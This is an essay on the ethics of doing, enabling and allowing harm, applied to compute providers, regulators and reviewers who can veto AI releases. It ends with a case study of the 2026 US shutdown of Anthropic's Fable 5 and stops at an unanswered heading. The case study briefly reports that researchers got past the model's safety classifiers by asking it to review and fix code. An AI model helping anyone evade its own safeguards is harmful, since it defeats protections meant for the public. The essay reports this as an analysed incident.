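Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, deny that the difference between doing, enabling and allowing harm matters in itself. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, the American philosopher James Rachels held that letting someone die is just as bad as killing him. His best-known argument compares two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. If Jones is no better than Smith, then killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and most killings must be worse for some other reason, such as the motive. A judge who agrees would not blame a cloud company any less because it only rented out the machines. She would consider what the company knew and what losses refusing would have caused.

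Foot replied that Jones had a strong duty to save the boy, out of charity and because of the special care that adults owe to children. Jones broke that duty and Smith broke the duty not to kill, and the two wrongs happen to be equally bad here, but that doesn't mean they always are. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, argued that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason than a private citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a burglar. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equals even in this case. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

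Foot's reply applies to vetoes. A regulator or safety committee has a duty to look out for harm, so, as with Jones, saying that it only allowed the harm is a weak defense. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters most for an actor without that kind of role, such as a compute provider.

### Removing a barrier

A veto is a barrier, and a veto holder often contributes to a harm by taking one down. Foot classed this as allowing, but people's reactions to barrier cases vary widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several from the literature:

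- A doctor takes one patient off a respirator in order to save five others with it.
- A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of his income to a starving village, and he telephones to stop the payment.
- A firefighter sets up a net under someone falling from a burning building, and the victim's enemy pulls it away.
- An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor.

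The doctor and the man on the telephone seem merely to allow deaths. The enemy and the executioner seem to kill.

Samuel Rickless defends Foot's view that removing a barrier is morally equal to allowing harm. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of the net case. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, he would merely be allowing one person to die. In the gallows case, the man was under no threat until the executioner pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a harmful sequence and counts as doing harm in the ordinary sense.

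In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan held that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes killing and sometimes not. Someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if she provided the barrier herself and it either is not yet working or still needs her effort or resources. Otherwise she does the harm. The doctor provided the respirator, which needs continued support, so he allows a death. The payment to the village would have come from the man's own money and had not yet gone through, so he allows deaths too. The enemy removed a net that somebody else had provided, so he kills. The gallows are a problem for the rule because, if the executioner owns the trapdoor, keeping it shut arguably uses his resources, and the rule might then imply that he merely allows the hanging.

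McMahan was not sure how much the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *doing and allowing*, he found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole life lost as a result.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argued in a 2016 book on global poverty that enabling harm is distinct from both doing and allowing it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that their test has two conditions: the person's connection to the harm lies in something she did, and a complete causal process links that action to the victim. Someone who pushes a cart down a hill into a man below meets both conditions and does harm. Someone who sees the cart rolling and fails to put a rock in its way meets neither and allows harm. Someone who removes a rock already in the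 cart's way enables harm. She meets only the first condition, because no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to the man.

Their moral argument rests on what they call giving rise to cost. The victim would have been better off if the person who did or enabled the harm had been absent, but not if a person who merely allowed it had been. They conclude that people must accept the greatest costs to avoid doing harm, lower costs to avoid enabling it, and the lowest to avoid allowing it. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, counts supplying the means as enabling. A country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which then terrorises its people, enables that harm, and doing so knowingly is an especially serious way of contributing to it.

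*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) separately argues, against Rickless, that people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Removing the obstacle leaves these people exposed in a way that never putting one up does not.

Fiona Woollard, a British philosopher, agrees that enabling differs morally from other kinds of allowing, but she thinks Barry and Øverland neglected ownership. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. Barry and Øverland's test implies that Bob enables the death, whoever owns the car. Woollard holds that he does harm if the car is Victor's and merely allows it if the car is his own. If Bob had a snakebite and needed to reach a hospital, he could permissibly take his own car but not Victor's. Woollard also thinks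 Barry and Øverland define a causal process too narrowly when they explain it through the transfer or release of energy. A registrar's declaration of marriage, a bank transfer and a new law can all be links in an unbroken sequence.

Barry replied that ownership affects how bad an act of enabling is without changing what kind of act it is. Refusing an easy rescue is much worse than refusing one in which the rescuer would lose both legs, but both are cases of allowing harm. He also wanted categories that do not depend on prior moral judgements. Everyone agrees that it is worse to violate someone's property rights than not to, so if those rights helped to define "doing harm", the finding that doing harm is worse would be unsurprising.

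Barry's approach is easier to apply to a veto holder, because one can first establish what the actor did and then ask whose protection it removed. But his reply concentrates on ownership, and Woollard's point about registrars and laws is the harder problem here, because AI vetoes consist largely of signatures, licences and account settings, and energy transfer is a poor guide to any of them. The growing number of categories also raises a more general doubt. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the same literature, suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing may not mark a deep division in nature.

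### What people said about the carts

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether people who are not philosophers recognise enabling as a separate category. They wrote four short stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom:

- Push: John pushes the cart.
- Stayback: the cart is already rolling, and John does not put a rock in its way.
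- Remove: John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.
- Interpose: John puts down a rock that prevents Tom from getting out of the way.

Each story had two versions. In the culpable version, John knew Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it. In the innocent version, he did not know and could not have been expected to.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with 240 new participants in the United States from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read one version of one story, so each version received 30 answers. In the first experiment, participants chose whether John's conduct was "doing harm" or "allowing harm". The second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

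| Story | Called "doing" (two options) | Called "enabling" (three options) | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback, culpable | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, innocent | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Remove, culpable | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Interpose, culpable | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
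| Interpose, innocent | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |

When participants had only two options, their answers about Remove and Interpose fell between those about Push and Stayback. Compared with Push, the odds of answering "allowing" were 3.7 times higher for Remove and 32.5 times higher for Stayback, after controlling for John's culpability. Remove and Interpose therefore fit the old two-way division badly.

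The evidence that people put them in a third category is weaker. For the culpable version of Remove, 11 participants chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing. The overall difference between Remove and Push in the use of "enabling" was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Just over half of those who read the innocent version of Push also called it enabling, although John had pushed the cart himself. Some participants may have used the word as a milder accusation. In an earlier experiment with only two options, the share calling Push "doing" fell from 83% to 57% when John was innocent, yet Barry and Øverland wrote in their later book that everyone classifies Push the same way whatever the pusher knew.

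The compensation ratings are more useful to a judge. When John knew what would happen, participants held him about as liable for removing or interposing a rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more liable than for standing by. When he was innocent, they treated removing or interposing a rock like standing by, and only pushing the cart made him much more liable. What a person knew therefore seems to affect his liability far more when he enables harm than when he does it. But the culpable stories differed from the innocent ones both in what John knew and in how easily he could avoid the harm, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Also, no one in the stories makes a decision after John acts and before Tom is injured, whereas in an AI release a developer or user nearly always does.

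### Six acts of a veto holder

None of these philosophers was writing about vetoes over AI, so applying their theories to such vetoes takes some extrapolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in 2023 that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet.

The initiator's position is the clearest. A developer that releases a system which injures people directly does harm. If a criminal uses the system to attack a hospital, the criminal does the harm, and the developer is an enabler too. For a veto holder, the classification depends on what it did:

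| Act | Likeliest classification | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out compute | Enabling | Secure that it is more than standing by; hosting may count as doing |
| Renewing the contract | Enabling or doing | Depends on how one separates enabling from sustaining |
| Signing an approval | Enabling | Depends heavily on the theory |
| Staying silent when silence counts as consent | Allowing | Fairly secure, unless the actor owed an answer |
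| Lifting an earlier block | Enabling | Depends on the theory and on the kind of block |
| Not revoking access after learning of a danger | Allowing a harm that the actor had helped to make possible | Secure that the actor is no bystander; the strength of its duty is disputed |

**Renting out compute** resembles Barry's arms sale. The provider did something, but other people's decisions came between the rental and the injury. Rickless's argument that enabling is no worse than allowing does not obviously cover this case, because it concerns people who remove an obstacle to a threat already under way. A developer without computers poses little threat until someone supplies them. The presence of competitors does not change the classification either. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer tortures a man to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same, and nobody would say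 that the officer merely allowed the death.

Hosting a finished model differs from training one because the provider's own machines produce every harmful output for as long as the service runs. In Foot's terms, that could count as sustaining a harmful sequence, which is a way of doing harm.

**Renewing the contract** can count as either sustaining or enabling harm. Suppose a harmful system would have gone offline at the end of the month, but the provider signed for another year. The provider kept the sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped, which is Foot's definition of sustaining. It also supplied the means for another year, which could be described as enabling. Woollard has complained that Foot never explained how to tell the two apart, and this case shows why that matters. If the contract renews automatically, the provider signs nothing and may appear only to have allowed the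 harm. Foot's remark about the respirator suggests that a judge should give this difference little weight, since otherwise a company could improve its moral position by changing a default in its contracts.

**Signing an approval** divides the theories more than any other act. Suppose the law forbids a release without a certificate, and the regulator signs one. On Rickless's view, the regulator removes a barrier and merely allows what follows, provided the threat already existed. But if the release goes out automatically once the signature arrives, the regulator looks more like the person at the gallows lever. On McMahan's test, the regulator does harm, because the legislature put up the barrier, which stands without further effort and was already holding the release back. Woollard would probably agree, since she allows that a pronouncement can be a link in the sequence and the public arguably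 has a claim to the law's protection. Barry and Øverland would call it enabling. In practice, the label matters less here than for a compute provider, because the regulator had a duty to check the system whichever theory is right.

When a board approves a release by majority vote, a member may say that the motion would have passed without her vote. Barry imagines ten people voting on whether to hire a man to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour, so no single vote was necessary, but all eight are surely responsible along with the man they hired.

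**Staying silent** is harder to classify when the rules let a release go ahead unless the reviewer objects by a deadline. Most of the theories would treat silence as allowing, as in Stayback. The exception is the case of the actor who fails to turn up, which *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) describes as initiating a very short sequence by omission. In her later book, Woollard explained the case by saying that an absence can be part of a harmful sequence if it goes against what people normally take for granted. By that standard, a reviewer whom everyone expects to answer may do harm by saying nothing.

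Blair found a weakness in this explanation. In one of Woollard's cases, a woman who is fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief dies in a crash. She seems to have done harm, and according to the explanation this is because cars normally have brake cables. But if removing them became common in her neighbourhood, so that nobody expected them to be there, the explanation would imply that she merely allowed the death. A regulator could likewise come to count as merely allowing harm by letting every deadline pass until nobody expected it to act. A judge should therefore go by what the rules required of the reviewer, even if the reviewer had long ignored them.

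**Lifting an earlier block** is the closest match to Remove. On McMahan's test, whether it counts as doing or allowing harm depends on whose block it was, whether it was already in force, and whether it needed continued work. The Commerce Department lifted its own export controls in June 2026, but they were in force and would have stayed in force without further effort, so lifting them counts as doing any harm that followed. A provider that stopped checking a customer's requests by hand would merely allow harm, because that barrier needed continued work. A provider that cancelled a suspension before it took effect would also merely allow harm, like the man who telephoned his accountant.

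A government that blocks a model for two weeks and then relents can be in a worse moral position than one that never blocked it, even if that seems unfair. Barry and Øverland's idea of giving rise to cost does not settle the matter, because the result depends on the comparison. The victims would have been no better off if the government had never been involved, but the block would have protected them if the government had done nothing at the end of June. The argument from reliance in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* is a better guide. If a bank postponed its security repairs because a model that was good at hacking was off the market, lifting the block without notice wrongs the bank in a way that never imposing it would not have.

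### The supplier that learns of a danger

Suppose a provider rented machines to a developer in January, with no reason for suspicion, and learned in March that the developer's system was injuring people. If the provider leaves the developer's access in place, it seems merely to allow any further injuries, like anyone else who knows and does nothing, except that it supplied the machines.

Philosophers discuss this problem as "letting oneself do harm". Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* takes the standard case, Poisoner, from Jason Hanna. This morning Agent put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that Victim drinks from every afternoon. She can still warn him, and he will die if she doesn't. Failing to warn him would not itself be a killing, but it would allow her poisoning of the teapot to become one.

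In one variant, Agent has time either to warn Victim or to save two strangers from drowning. Most people think she must warn Victim, although an uninvolved person should save the two. So it matters that she created the danger. But in another variant, two people are about to drink the tea, and Agent can reach them only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do it. This suggests that failing to warn is not as bad as killing. If it were, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and she ought to run the stranger over.

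Unruh concludes that Agent allows harm but has a special obligation to the people she has endangered. This obligation is weaker than the duty not to kill and stronger than the duty to rescue a stranger, and Agent has it even if she was blameless. If one of the victims had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, Agent would still have to go back to the teapot as soon as she found out. The provider's most natural defence is that it rented out the machines in good faith, but by the same reasoning, that excuses only the rental in January, not its inaction in March.

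The obligation also applies to institutions that persist over time. Unruh's example is a city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches years ago and has not replaced them. The council lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have campaigned for new switches but did not merely allows it. A cloud company cannot escape the obligation by pointing out that its sales staff signed the contract and a different team received the warning. A rival company that never hosted the system merely allows the harm, as the pressure group does.

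The provider's obligation is presumably weaker than Agent's in Poisoner, because her poison kills directly, whereas the provider's machines only enabled someone else to do harm. But the provider's position is worse in another respect, because it is still running the machines and charging for them, while Agent had finished with the teapot by the afternoon. Quinn described a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that this passenger kills, because the train is running on his behalf. He would not be a killer, in Quinn's view, if he had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it. A provider that keeps a dangerous customer for the fees is like the passenger who wants to reach his destination, but one that hesitates because it doubts the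 warning has a better case.

So a provider that supplied the means cannot call itself a bystander once it knows of the danger. Jonathan Bennett doubted that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, but he still thought it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as if it meant "I had nothing to do with it". Legal responsibility is less clear-cut, as shown by *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider that kept serving customers accused of music piracy. The moral obligation does not require the provider to cut off access by whatever means it has. If it could stop the system only by shutting down a data centre that also ran a hospital's equipment, the patients would be a reason not to do so, like the stranger on the road.

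The obligation can begin before anything has gone wrong. Unruh argues that someone who tends to drive home drunk should order a taxi in advance, even an expensive one, because she can foresee whom she will endanger. Unruh also asks whether a person may disable a button that she might later need in order to undo her own act, and finds the doctrine unclear on this point. A compute provider faces a similar choice when a large customer asks for a contract that the provider cannot terminate early. If the provider would have a duty to revoke access on learning of a danger, it has a strong reason to keep the power to do so.

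## What did the actor know, and what would blocking have cost?

A compute provider that learns its customer's system is injuring people has a duty to act, because it supplied the machines. Providers will often reply that they never learned of any danger, since they rent machines to thousands of customers and do not inspect what those customers run. The strength of this reply depends on what the provider could have seen and how hard it should have looked. Whether the provider should have blocked the system also depends on what harm or loss a block would have caused, because even a well-informed provider may have had good reason to leave the system running.

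### What a compute provider can see

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one without opening the customer's files, because the two load the hardware differently. It can also tell how much computing power the job has used, because it bills for it. From this, the provider can usually tell that somebody is training a very large model, but it learns almost nothing about what the model will be able to do. It cannot find out what data the customer is training on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine, will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

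Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers. Securing systems mainly protects model weights and training data from theft. Keeping records lets investigators trace a harmful system to a real person or company, and verifying customers' claims can show, for example, whether a model has the licence the law requires. Only the fourth role, enforcing the rules, uses a veto, but a provider that keeps no records and verifies nothing must either use it without evidence or not use it at all. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines and banks already do similar work when they check identities and turn some customers away. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The order did not cover domestic customers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

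The table below suggests what a provider can plausibly claim not to have known. The moral judgements in the right-hand column go beyond what Heim and colleagues argue.

| Fact about the customer's work | Can the provider learn it? | Is ignorance a good excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Yes, by checking identity | No |
| How much computing power a job used | Yes, from billing data | No |
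| Whether the job trains a model or runs one | Probably, from how it uses the hardware | Rarely |
| What data the model learned from | Only with access or the customer's word | Usually, unless something gave reason to ask |
| Whether the customer ran safety tests | Only with access or the customer's word | Usually, unless something gave reason to ask |
| What a released model will do for its users | Yes, by trying it | Not after a credible warning |

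Amazon hosted Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, but its researchers found the way around the safeguards by writing prompts, not by inspecting the servers.

### Blameworthy ignorance

W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, began *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts the ship is safe, but repairs are expensive, and he talks himself into believing that it is. The ship sinks. Clifford thought the man guilty even though his belief was sincere, because he had reached it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford added that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

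The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a more ordinary failing in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it, unaware of the danger because he hadn't read a recent issue of a medical journal that he should have read. He was doing his best when he treated the baby, so his fault seems to lie in the earlier failure to read the journal, and philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the blinding. Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that an ignorant wrongdoer is to blame only if his ignorance goes back to an occasion when he knew he was neglecting a duty, and that we can seldom be confident there was one.

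Such an occasion is easier to find in a company, because companies record their decisions. If a provider priced a monitoring system, saw what it would catch and dropped it to save money, the minutes will show when it chose not to know. On Rosen's view, a provider that never considered monitoring has a better defence, which would reward firms for thinking less about their customers. A judge can avoid this by asking what a competent provider in the same position would have known. A provider could then plead ignorance of its customers' training data, but not of a very large training run in its own data centre. The standard shouldn't be much stricter than that, because hospitals and businesses keep confidential records on rented machines and most of them are doing nothing wrong.

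### Knowing how to prevent a harm, and at what price

Counterfactual responsibility takes no account of knowledge. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, added it to the formal theory with an example from traffic. A truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a crossing. A car driver can avoid it either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she cannot judge. She slows down, and they collide. She had a way to prevent the crash but did not know which it was, so Naumov and Tao do not blame her. They would blame a self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio and slowed down anyway. On their definition, an actor is blameable for an outcome if two conditions hold:

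- The outcome happened.
- At least one of the actor's options would have prevented it in every situation that the actor could not tell apart from the real one.

The car driver had no such option, but a veto holder nearly always does, because refusing consent ensures that the system does no harm, whether or not it is dangerous. So a regulator that reviewed a system carefully, found nothing wrong and approved it would still be to blame for any harm it caused. This seems too harsh. The definition requires the actor to know how to prevent the outcome, but not to know that the outcome is coming. Naumov and Tao chose this because a murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that his victim died. But the murderer knew that he was putting someone in danger, and the regulator did not.

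The definition also ignores cost. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each worth $1 million a year, and knows that one of them is running a system that attacks hospitals, but not which one. Cutting off all 1,000 would certainly stop the attacks, so by this definition the provider is blameable if it doesn't. Yet hardly anyone would expect it to give up its whole business.

*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) measures blame by the sacrifice that prevention would have required. It discusses a two-year-old girl, nicknamed Little Yueyue by the Chinese media, whom a van ran over in Foshan in 2011. Eighteen people passed by before a stranger helped. After a similar death in 2017, a post on a Chinese social network defended the passers-by by saying that a helper might have to pay the medical bill. The fear had some basis, because a court in Nanjing had once ordered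 a young man to pay 40% of the medical costs of a woman he had helped after a fall.

In Cao and Naumov's system, an actor is blameable with degree *s* if the outcome happened and the actor had an option, costing no more than *s*, that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A lower *s* means more blame, because a smaller sacrifice would have been enough. For the provider with 1,000 customers, the lowest *s* is $1 billion if it cannot identify the attacker and $1 million if it can. If a $5 million audit would identify the attacker, prevention costs $6 million in total, and the provider can no longer use the $1 billion cost as an excuse. An actor's blame for doing nothing therefore depends partly on what it could have cheaply found out.

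Cao and Naumov count the whole cost of the preventive act, while Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count only the extra cost compared with what the actor actually did. The second method suits cases where the actor cut corners. For example, a provider might spend $1.9 million on a superficial review when $2 million would have bought one that caught the danger. Preventing the harm would then have cost the provider an extra $100,000.

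Both methods count only the actor's own losses, so they are a poor guide for regulators. A regulator that blocks a medical system loses almost nothing, while patients may lose a great deal.

### A court's test for failing to prevent

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had sued Serbia before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, under the 1948 convention that obliges states to prevent genocide as well as to refrain from it. In its 2007 judgment, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had failed to prevent it. Its test had three parts:

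1. Capacity to influence. A state must act if it can influence the people who are likely to commit the crime, and the more influence it has, the more it must do. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb forces.
2. Awareness of a serious risk. The duty begins when the state learns of the risk or should normally have learned of it. Complicity would have required more, namely knowledge that a genocide was about to happen or had begun.
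3. Reasonable means. The state must use every lawful means reasonably available to it, though it does not have to succeed. Serbia's leaders had done nothing.

The court held that a state can break its duty to prevent genocide even if its efforts would have failed anyway. A state's claim that it would have failed is hard to prove, and several states that each did their duty might together have succeeded where one alone would have failed. The same reasoning applies to three cloud companies that each say another would have hosted a harmful system. The likely effect of Serbia's efforts did matter for compensation, however. Bosnia could not show that those efforts would have averted the genocide, so the court declared that Serbia had broken its duty but did not order it to pay anything.

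Suppose security researchers send a compute provider good evidence that a hosted system is helping criminals. The provider has influence because the system runs on its machines, and it now knows of a serious risk. It could question the customer, demand tests, restrict the service or suspend it. Doing none of these things fails the test, even if the customer would have moved to a competitor the next day. But the provider passes if it investigates promptly and accepts a reassurance that turns out to be false, even though people have been hurt. The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board would probably fail over the trial of Bing in India, if Kokotajlo's account is right and the reports of strange behaviour amounted to a warning of serious risk.

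The judges said they were not setting a rule for every duty to prevent, and no treaty imposes a comparable duty on cloud companies. The test is also of little use to a veto holder worried about blocking a safe system, because preventing a genocide destroys nothing of value.

### How likely must the harm be?

In the invented case, a safe release produces $10 million in benefit and a harmful one produces $90 million in harm. Let *p* be the chance that the system is harmful. Blocking avoids the harm with probability *p* and loses the benefit with probability 1 − *p*, so it is the better choice when 90*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10%. In general, the threshold for blocking is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. If the possible harm were $990 million, the threshold would be 1%.

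A veto holder that follows this rule will often block harmless systems. If it blocks 100 systems that each have an 11% chance of being harmful, about 89 of the blocks will be wrongful, even though each was the right decision on the evidence. So whether a block was wrongful doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for it.

The threshold depends heavily on how much of the harm a block would prevent and whether the block is temporary. If criminals could do nine-tenths of the damage with another model, a block averts only $9 million of harm, and the chance of harm has to exceed 53% to justify it (10 ÷ 19). A temporary block costs much less than a permanent one. If a short pause costs users $500,000 and gives reviewers time to find out for certain whether the system is safe, a chance of harm of about 0.6% justifies the pause (0.5 ÷ 90.5).

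Some people will object that gains to users can cancel out injuries to others in this sum. Anyone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to benefit them will want a lower threshold. The chance of harm is also hard to estimate for a new kind of system, so one honest reviewer may put it at 2% and another at 20%.

### When several reviewers must consent

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of harmful systems and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Three reviewers let a harmful system through only if all three miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But a safe system also needs all three to pass it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so they wrongly block the other 27.1%. The last column of the table uses the costs from the invented case and assumes that one proposal in ten is harmful.

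| Reviewers who must all consent | Harmful systems missed | Safe systems wrongly blocked | Average loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | $9.00 million |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | $3.60 million |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | $2.52 million |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27.1% | $2.68 million |
| 4 | 0.8% | 34.4% | $3.17 million |

The second reviewer is well worth having, but the third harms users more than it protects potential victims. The best number of reviewers depends on what share of proposals are harmful. A third would be worth adding if 30 in 100 were harmful, but if only one in 100 were, even a single reviewer this inaccurate would do more harm than good.

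Real reviewers' errors are rarely independent. Reviewers tend to use the same methods and read the same test results, often from the developer, and each may relax because others are checking too. Suppose that 20 of every 100 harmful systems have a flaw that no current test reveals, and that each reviewer independently misses 10 of the other 80. Each reviewer still misses 30%, as before, but three together miss about 20%, instead of the 2.7% they would miss if their errors were fully independent. Linked errors also reduce wrongful blocks, since three reviewers who always agree are no stricter than one. But they mean that a launch that has passed five reviews may be hardly safer than one that has passed a single review, so a judge should ask how much new evidence each reviewer gathered.

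### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied situations in which any member of a group can act alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Even if everyone means well, groups like this act too often because the most optimistic member decides. Conversely, if every member can spoil an initiative, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group acts too rarely.

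The third reviewer does more harm than good because too few of its alarms concern harmful systems. Take 10,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of these, 90 harmful and 7,290 safe proposals pass both of the first two reviewers. The third then raises the alarm over 63 of the 90 and 729 of the 7,290, so only 8% of these alarms concern a harmful system, which is below the 10% threshold. A third reviewer that knows the other two consented should therefore usually consent as well, even if it has doubts.

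Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share their evidence before anyone acts, or give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. A reviewer can also ask how likely it is to be right if it is the only one objecting. But if the first two reviewers relied on the same report, their consent counts as only one reviewer's, and the chance that the system is harmful rises back to 21%, which justifies a block. A reviewer who has found something the others never saw should show it to them rather than defer.

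The AI industry faces the unilateralist's curse in both directions. When several developers can each release a dangerous kind of model, the most optimistic one may release it first. But each release also has to get past several veto holders, and the most pessimistic one may block it. We can't tell from the curse alone whether the result is too many releases or too few.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

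Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other. Mythos went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Fable went to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its staff, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. According to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*, the American government had heard about the launch several times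 and raised no objection.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* noted that Amazon would not confirm this. According to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a person familiar with the discussions said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* mentions that Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first. aicentral counted at least five other companies that contacted officials that Thursday and Friday.

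Accounts of the Friday differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both officials' claim that they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable and a different account from a source at Anthropic. The source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and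 that officials had issued the order reluctantly.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the order. Jimmy Goodrich, who generally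 supports controls on advanced AI, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian staff from doing research.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable came back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

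### What the shutdown cost

Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic said Fable reached hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use the slightly older Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two. Mythos users lost a tool for finding flaws in their own defences. Companies whose software called Fable or Mythos automatically faced interruptions and had to find every such call. Customers who had upgraded to get Fable could claim a partial refund if they cancelled before 20 June, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*.

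Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out how hard that is with a main product off the market. Chinese competitors gained some customers' attention. Zhipu AI announced a new open model within a day and cited the ban as a reason foreign customers could not rely on American models. Its shares closed 33% higher on the Monday. The model must have been nearly ready before the ban, so the shutdown probably helped Zhipu's marketing more than its technology.

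Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But it also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often, a drawback that has outlasted the shutdown.

### Was the block wrongful?

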